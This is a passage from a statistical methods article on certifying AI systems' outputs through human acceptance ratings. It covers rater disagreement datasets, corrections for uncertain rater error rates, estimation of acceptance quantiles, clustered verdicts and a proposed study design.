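| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the chatbot's answers | 14% | 24% |

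Each column adds up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. "Errors" here means flaws in the chatbot's answers, so the 14% and 24% are not rates of rater error.

The researchers developed the categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset and assigned the causes without asking the raters. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more disagreements from each dataset to see whether they agreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6, which is fair for such a task but leaves room for doubt about individual cases.

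The study has no comparison with pairs on which raters agreed. Nearly any two chatbot answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for an explanation of a disagreement will usually find one. Length would be a more convincing cause if the same researchers had also classified unanimous pairs, without knowing which pairs had split the raters, and had found large differences in length much less often among the unanimous pairs.

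A split over preference is also a weaker form of disagreement than a split over acceptance, because people who prefer different answers may be happy with both. HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, so a certifier could set a passing score and calculate acceptance rates from the individual scores. HelpSteer2's original public release would have understated disagreement, because it left out the pairs raters disagreed on most. MultiPref raters only compared answers, so their labels do not show whether they would accept either one.

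AI judges picked a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a language model did so in 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained models to identify divisive pairs, and the best one ranked a divisive pair above an agreed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model might help a certifier decide which outputs need more raters, but it could not replace the raters.

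### Which certificates the data could support

Two more datasets record who gave each label. PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons of answers from 21 language models, made by 1,500 people. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Its raters picked the best of four answers, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

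The logic of the 59-person test gives an upper limit on what each dataset could certify about a single item. If all n raters give the same verdict, the certifier can claim with 95% confidence that at least 0.05^(1/n) of the population agrees. The last column of the table applies this formula, on the generous assumptions that the raters are a random sample and make no mistakes:

| Dataset | Population | Task | Raters per item | Repeated judgements | Strongest certificate for one item |
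|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | US raters, recruited by age and ethnicity | Safety of a chatbot's reply | 104 after removals | None | At least 97% find the reply safe |
| DICES-990 | Raters in India and the US | Safety of a chatbot's reply | 60 to 70 | None described | At least 95% find it safe |
| PRISM | 1,500 people, with balanced US and UK samples | Comparing chatbot answers | 1 | None mentioned | Nothing useful; only averages over many prompts |
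| Community Alignment | Raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choosing the best of four answers | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | None mentioned | At least 74% prefer the answer to three others |
| DIVE | US and UK raters in 30 equal groups | Harmfulness of an image | About 32 | None described | At least 91% find the image harmless |

DICES-350 contains no retests, because its 43,050 rows are exactly 350 conversations times 123 raters. DIVE checked whether raters answered related questions consistently, which is different from asking the same question twice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list a training phase, attention tests and audits of raters' explanations as quality checks for Community Alignment, and they mention no retests in either that dataset or PRISM.

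Without retests, a certifier has to assume the error rates. If neither rate exceeds 10% in DICES-350, the observed acceptance rate of 61% is consistent with a true rate of 57% to 68%. That range is nearly twice as wide as the range that comes from coding "unsure" in different ways.

Some datasets include raters' written reasons, which could reveal some misreadings. Community Alignment has them for 44% of comparisons, and DIVE has 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings. But nobody appears to have shown these raters their reasons again, as the VariErr study did with its own raters.

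The certifier must also be careful about the populations in the table. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that a claim about human preferences must state whose preferences count, and that estimates for finer groups may depend on far fewer people. DICES-350 has 13 multiracial raters after the removals, so even if they all accept a reply, the certifier can claim only that at least 79% of such people do. In DIVE, each of the 30 groups typically supplies one rating per image. These groups are also equal in size rather than proportional to their shares of the public, so the certifier would have to weight them, which makes the estimate less precise.

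No dataset in the table could certify a whole system, because none contains a random sample of a system's ordinary outputs. DICES used provocative conversations and DIVE favoured divisive images. For the first prompt of each Community Alignment conversation, three of the four answers came from a model that the researchers had told to represent diverse values. This was reasonable, because chatbots' usual answers are so alike that choosing between them reveals little about what people want. But it probably caused more disagreement than a normal set of answers would.

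### How many raters and items

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES-350 and two other datasets to estimate how many ratings a repeatable evaluation needs to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In each simulation, they drew a set of items and human ratings to serve as the standard. They drew the good model's answers from the same human ratings, and made the worse model by changing a fraction of such answers at random. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of items and raters and recorded when the difference became statistically significant.

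How the ratings are sampled matters because one strict rater in DICES-350 lowers the acceptance rates of all 350 replies. Earlier work treated the ratings of each item as independent of the others. Pandita and colleagues also sampled whole raters, keeping each rater's ratings across items. For a dataset of toxic comments, in which the same raters had labelled batches of 20, they sampled raters within batches.

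The next table shows the smallest total number of ratings that separated the two models when the worse one had 30% of its answers changed, with the number of raters per item in brackets:

| Dataset and measure | Each item's ratings drawn separately | Raters followed across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, most common label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES-350, share of raters giving each label | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
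| Toxic comments, most common label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxic comments, share of raters giving each label | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Tracking which rater gave each rating made every result less certain and often raised the number of ratings or raters needed. The effect was stronger when the models differed less. On DICES-350, with 20% of answers changed, 25,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by the most common label if the researchers ignored who gave each rating, but 50,000 were not enough if they tracked the raters.

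The rows about shares matter most to a certifier, because an acceptance rate is a share of people. On DICES-350, these measures needed fewer ratings in total but many more people per item, up to 100. The toxicity results seem to favour one rater per item, but that may only be because few people had rated each comment. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 to five raters, the results were much like those from the toxicity data.

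These numbers can't serve as sample sizes for a certificate, because changing 30% of a model's answers is a large deterioration, and distinguishing an acceptance rate of 88% from one of 90% would take far more data. The simulations also use the recorded human ratings as the standard, so a model that reproduced the raters' mistakes at the same rate would count as perfect.

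## How can a certificate allow for uncertain error rates?

A certifier who retests or interviews raters gets only an estimate of their error rates, often from a few hundred cases. If the certifier treats that estimate as exact, they will pass inadequate systems more often than the certificate states. Feng and colleagues designed a test that allows for this uncertainty. They wrote it for AI judges that check other models' outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for human raters.

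### Shifting the threshold and widening the margin

The certifier sets a limit, r, on the true rejection rate, and collects two sets of data. One is a large set of ordinary verdicts. The other is a small calibration set, in which the certifier knows both the recorded verdict and the true label. The calibration set gives estimates of the false rejection rate, a, and the false acceptance rate, b. If the true rejection rate were exactly r, the expected share of recorded rejections would be

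h = (1 − r)a + r(1 − b),

which is the misclassification formula written for rejections. The certifier then subtracts a margin for chance error. At the 5% level, the system passes if its observed rejection rate is below

h − 1.645 × √[ h(1 − h)/n + r²b(1 − b)/n(R) + (1 − r)²a(1 − a)/n(A) ].

Here n is the number of ordinary verdicts, and n(R) and n(A) are the numbers of true rejections and true acceptances in the calibration set. The three terms under the root are the variances from sampling the verdicts, estimating b and estimating a.

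Suppose a certifier wants to show that the true rejection rate is below 10%. In the calibration set, raters recorded 90% of the 50 true rejections and 5% of the 200 true acceptances as rejections. There are 10,000 ordinary verdicts. A system exactly at the limit would have an expected observed rejection rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 13.5%. The margin is 2.5 percentage points, so the system passes only if the observed rate is below about 11.0%.

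Most of the margin comes from the calibration set. The estimate of the false rejection rate contributes 87% of the variance, the estimate of the false acceptance rate 8%, and the 10,000 verdicts only 5%. Unlimited further verdicts would raise the threshold only to 11.1%, while 200 more true acceptances in the calibration set would raise it to 11.7%. Lee and colleagues propose dividing calibration labels between the two kinds adaptively, which shortens the confidence interval. In this case the best division of the 250 labels is about 33 and 217, so the certifier would gain little by changing the current division.

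### The cost of not knowing the error rates

An observed rejection rate of 11.0% corresponds to a true rate of about 7.1%, so a system's true rate has to be almost three points below the 10% limit for the system to have an even chance of passing. If the certifier knew the error rates exactly, the threshold for the observed rate would be 12.9%, and a true rate of 9.3% would give the same chance. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap".

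The certifier could also ignore the ordinary verdicts and use only the true labels in the calibration set, provided they come from a random sample. Feng and colleagues show that with large samples, and a true rejection rate of R, adding the ordinary verdicts helps only if

(1 − a − b)² > [ r²b(1 − b)/R + (1 − r)²a(1 − a)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

With the error rates above and a true rejection rate of 7%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.83, so the certifier would do slightly better to discard the 10,000 verdicts.

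A third method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of them. It takes the true rejection rate in the calibration set and adjusts it according to how far the recorded rejection rate there differs from the recorded rate in the large sample. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually many recorded rejections, the method lowers the estimate. It doesn't need the error rates at all. The next table compares the methods, assuming a calibration set of 700 random cases, which is about how many it takes to find 50 true rejections at a rate of 7%:

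| Method | True rejection rate that gives an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| True labels only | 8.1% |
| Feng and colleagues' test | 8.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.8% |
| Error rates known exactly | 9.3% |

Feng and colleagues found a similar order. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 calibration labels and 10,000 verdicts, every method kept false passes within 5%. Their test passed more good systems than a test using only true labels when the judge was accurate, but lost this advantage when the judge wrongly flagged half of the good outputs. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their test, but never as well as a test given the exact error rates. Experiments with AI judges on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's answers gave broadly the same results.

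They prefer their own test because it shows how the judge errs, which helps a certifier choose or improve a judge. That is a fair reason when the judge is an AI. A certifier of human acceptance could estimate the error rates for diagnosis and still use prediction-powered inference for the decision.

Outside knowledge can narrow the gap. If the certifier is sure that the false rejection rate is between 3% and 7%, the test can ignore estimates outside that range. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, these limits helped most when there were fewer than 50 calibration labels. But if the true rate lies outside the range, the risk of a false pass can exceed 5%.

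### When the 5% limit fails

The paper describes the 5% limit as a guarantee for finite samples, but its theorem adds terms to the 5%. These terms shrink with the square root of each sample size, and the theorem gives no figures for them. In the worked case, the actual risk of a false pass is about 3%, which is still below the limit.

Uncertain error rates matter when one kind of case is scarce. Suppose raters record only 60% of true rejections as rejections, and the calibration set contains five true rejections. The raters have an 8% chance of recording all five correctly. If they do, the formula puts the false acceptance rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and a system at the limit would almost certainly pass. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this problem with a Bayesian calculation that allows for errors even when the calibration set contains none.

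Feng and colleagues give several examples in which sets of 25 calibration labels led to different decisions. The classifier of hateful tweets and the AI judge were the same each time, yet the judge's estimated false rejection rate was 53%, 0%, 16% and 8% in four calibration sets. The 53% estimate arose because the judge wrongly rejected nine of 17 correct answers. This estimate raised the threshold to 46%, and the classifier passed a 30% limit although its true error rate was 41%.

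A larger calibration set would make such accidents rarer, but it would not show that the error rates apply to the outputs under test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* makes this point about its own correction, which rests on 48 calibration cases in each arm of an experiment. Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − a − b separately for each system and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. On mathematics questions, the estimate for one of his judges was 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on another's. The interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but also allows a large gap, so it doesn't justify using the same error rates for both models.

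### Settled judgements as calibration labels

Feng and colleagues assume that each output has one true label, and they leave tasks where people disagree for future research. In an acceptance study, the true label depends on the person as well as the output.

The formula still works if the certifier treats each pairing of a person with an output as a separate case. The limit r then applies to the share of pairings in which the person's settled judgement is to reject, and both sets of data must come from randomly chosen pairings. Each calibration label must be the settled judgement of the person who gave the verdict, because labels from experts or a majority would misclassify sincere objections as false rejections.

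To learn a rater's settled judgement, an interviewer could ask her to reread the reply, explain the question in her own words, give a verdict and say why. The interviewer shouldn't show her the verdict she gave earlier, because seeing it would probably pull her new verdict towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges a similar effect in its human labels, which were pulled towards the AI judge's verdict because the labelling form displayed it. Interviews can also go wrong in other ways, and the margin in the formula doesn't allow for mistakes in the calibration labels.

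Finding hidden objections takes many interviews. If 7% of settled judgements are rejections and raters conceal a tenth of them, only about one in 127 recorded acceptances hides an objection. But interviewing only the people who pressed "reject" would inflate the certified figure. The certifier may interview a larger share of rejecters than of accepters, as long as they weight the interviews to restore the original proportions.

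### Recovering a distribution from a few verdicts

So far the test has certified an average acceptance rate over people and outputs. Certifying an acceptance quantile requires the distribution of acceptance rates across outputs, which is hard to estimate when only a few people judge each output.

The psychometrician F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*). He wanted to know how ability varied in a population when each person had answered only a few test questions. The individual scores were too rough to show this, but the pattern of scores across many people contained more information.

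Tian and colleagues extract that information from groups of verdicts on the same output. Suppose every reply has an acceptance rate of 0.9. Two randomly chosen raters of a reply will then both accept it 0.9² = 81% of the time. If instead half of the replies have a rate of 1.0 and half a rate of 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but two raters both accept 82% of the time. The share of agreeing pairs therefore reveals how much the replies vary. In general, if X(i) of t raters accept output i, the average of

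C(X(i), k) / C(t, k)

over all outputs estimates the average of the kth power of the acceptance rates. C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from t. A program calculates this for every k from 1 to t and then searches for a distribution that matches all the averages.

Verdicts from t raters per output give no information beyond these t averages. With two raters per reply, the certifier could not tell the mixture of 1.0 and 0.8 from one in which 80% of replies have a rate of 0.95 and 20% have a rate of 0.7. The 10% quantile is 0.8 in the first mixture and 0.7 in the second. A third rater separates them in principle, but in a sample of 1,000 replies, the expected numbers with zero, one, two and three acceptances would each differ by fewer than five between the two mixtures.

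The method of Vinayak and colleagues starts from the number of outputs that received each possible count of acceptances, and looks for the distribution that makes these numbers most probable. It needs no tuning and copes better with larger panels, because the averages of high powers become very unreliable. If N is the number of outputs, the errors shrink as follows:

| Method | Typical error with many outputs |
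|---|---|
| Raw shares | 1/√t |
| Matching averages | 1/t, but only while t is small compared with log N |
| Most probable distribution | 1/t while t is small compared with log N, then 1/√(t log N) |

These are rates of improvement with unstated constants, so a certifier can't calculate a confidence interval from them. Tian and colleagues do give a bound with constants, but with ten raters per output it allows an error of at least 0.31, out of a maximum of 1. The bound also includes a term that grows as 3^t, where t is the number of raters per output, and shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of outputs. They also prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), or 0.025 with ten raters, for every distribution.

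Similar limits apply when a certifier compares outputs before and after an event, such as a widely reported accident. *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and Kakade, 2019) gives an example in which half the units rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the other half fall from 0.75 to 0.25. The distribution is the same afterwards even though every unit has changed, so the certifier has to follow individual outputs.

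### From a distribution to a certified quantile

A very accurate estimate of the distribution can still give a badly wrong quantile. Those bounds measure error as the average distance that acceptance rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Suppose 9% of outputs have an acceptance rate of 0.45 and the rest have 0.95, so the 10% quantile is 0.95. An estimate that puts 11% of outputs at 0.45 and the rest at 0.95 has an average error of only 0.01, but its 10% quantile is 0.45.

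A certificate therefore needs a confidence limit for the quantile itself. Suppose 1,000 replies all have an acceptance rate of 0.9, and ten different people judge each one without error. Before looking at the data, the certifier decides to count the replies that at least five people reject. That count will be about two. If a tenth of the system's replies had acceptance rates of 0.76 or less, we would expect a count of about seven, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be under 5%. The certifier can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the 10% quantile is at least 0.76. With 100 raters per reply and a cut-off of 20 rejections, this limit rises to about 0.86, still below the true value of 0.9.

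*Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (Basu, Brill and Yekutieli, 2023) develops this kind of test for any quantile, without assuming a shape for the distribution. In its simulated example, each of 80 units has its own success rate and 20 trials. The true 40% quantile of the success rates is 0.43. Its 95% upper confidence limit would be 0.47 if the success rates could be observed directly, but the best limit obtained from the trials was 0.63.

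More units would have helped only a little. The table gives the smallest upper limit that their method can reach for the same distribution with an unlimited number of units:

| Trials per unit | Smallest upper limit for a true quantile of 0.43 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |

A certificate needs a lower limit, which the same method provides if the certifier counts rejections instead of acceptances. Basu and colleagues leave open whether another method could give tighter limits without further assumptions. The penalty also depends on the distribution and the quantile, so a certifier should simulate plausible cases before deciding how many raters to hire.

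These methods all recover the distribution of observed acceptance rates, so none of them removes rater error. If the error rates are the same for every output, errors don't change the order of the outputs by acceptance rate, and the certifier can correct a quantile with the formula for a single rate. With 5% errors in both directions, the limit of 0.76 becomes (0.76 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.79. With 10% false acceptances and no false rejections, it becomes 0.73. If raters are more careless with long replies than with short ones, the order can change, and the certifier has to correct long and short replies separately before combining them.

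### People as the sample

The worked case assumed 10,000 independent verdicts. If 50 people each judge 200 outputs, there are still 10,000 verdicts, but one unusually strict person affects 200 of them. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's verdicts on different outputs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of an average of n verdicts from one such cluster:

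(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of a single verdict. The n verdicts are therefore worth only n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, nine verdicts from one person are worth five, 81 are worth nine, and no number is worth ten. The 10,000 verdicts from 50 people are worth about 480, and the threshold in the worked case falls from 11.0% to 10.0%.

A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. In the earlier example, where lenient people accept a reply 88% of the time and strict people 50%, the correlation across similar replies would be 0.17. One person's verdicts, however many they gave, could then never carry more information than about six independent verdicts.

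The same problem is severe when an AI judge answers the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten answers from the most consistent model were equivalent to 1.12 independent answers, and so were twenty. For the least consistent model, ten answers were equivalent to 1.81 independent answers and twenty to 1.89.

Quantile estimates can also be wrong when the same raters judge every output, because the methods for recovering a distribution assume that each output gets its own random draw of raters. Suppose 20% of the population would reject every one of 200 replies about leaving children unsupervised, and everyone else would accept them. A random panel of ten has an 11% chance of including none of the people who object. If such a panel judges every reply, all 200 will look unanimously acceptable. If a new panel judges each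 reply, only about 21 will look unanimously acceptable, and at least one rater will reject each of the others.

Pandita and colleagues compared two simulated models on 5,000 ratings from DICES-350. The p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they took this into account, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A certifier can allow for this by resampling people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, combines resampling with an allowance for uncertain error rates. Each repetition draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the observed rate, draws new values for the two error rates, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions form the confidence interval. An acceptance study would resample people instead of papers, keeping each person's verdicts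 together, and would also resample outputs if the claim covers a whole system. The method still assumes that the error rates are the same in all cases.

### Reporting when the decision flips

Suppose the system in the worked case has an observed rejection rate of 10.5%, based on one verdict from each of 10,000 people. It passes, since the threshold is 11.0%. A reader who doubts the calibration set needs to know how wrong it would have to be to change the result. The next table gives the upper 95% limit on the true rejection rate for various assumed error rates. The certificate stands wherever the limit is below 10%:

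| False acceptance rate | No false rejections | 2% false rejections | 5% false rejections | False rejection rate at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 9.2% | 4.4% |

The false rejection rate on the calibration set was 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.4% to 9.0%. If raters hide 10% of their objections, the decision changes at a false rejection rate of 2.2%, just outside the interval. If they hide 30%, it changes at 4.4%, well inside the interval. The certificate therefore depends heavily on the evidence that raters hide few objections, which consists of 50 true rejections.

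The certifier can also report how many calibration labels would have to change to overturn the result. In this case, ten of the 200 people with a settled judgement to accept had recorded a rejection. If the interviewer misjudged two of those ten, who really did object, the threshold falls to 10.4% and the system fails, even though the certificate was based on 10,000 verdicts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports its results this way. Changing seven of 600 labels would erase one of the differences it found, and erasing another would take 50 changes.

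### A study design

A certifier could put these pieces together as follows:

1. **Fix the definitions before collecting verdicts.** Write down the population, the outputs, the exact question, what counts as an error, how to treat people with no settled view, and the rules for removing raters. Choose the threshold and any cut-offs for the quantile test at the same time.
2. **Recruit many people and give each a few outputs.** If 1,000 people each judge ten of 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, every output gets ten raters. Assign the outputs at random, so that overlapping sets connect the raters and allow comparisons of severity.
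3. **Retest a random sample of pairings, including acceptances.** Leave a few weeks between the two verdicts.
4. **Interview a separate random sample about their settled judgements.** This can catch the repeated errors that retests miss. Leave these people's verdicts out of the main sample, because the usual formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it, assumes that the two samples are independent.
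5. **Compare error rates across kinds of output.** If they differ between long and short replies, or between subjects, estimate and correct them separately.
6. **Calculate the certificate by resampling people, outputs and calibration cases.**
7. **Publish the result for a range of error rates.** Include the rates at which the decision flips and the number of calibration labels that would reverse it.

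Interviews will probably take up most of the budget. In the worked case, finding 50 true rejections means interviewing about 700 people, and the estimate of the false acceptance rate will still depend on about five people who hid their objections. A certifier who can't afford that many interviews should assume a high false acceptance rate, even though some good systems will then fail certification.
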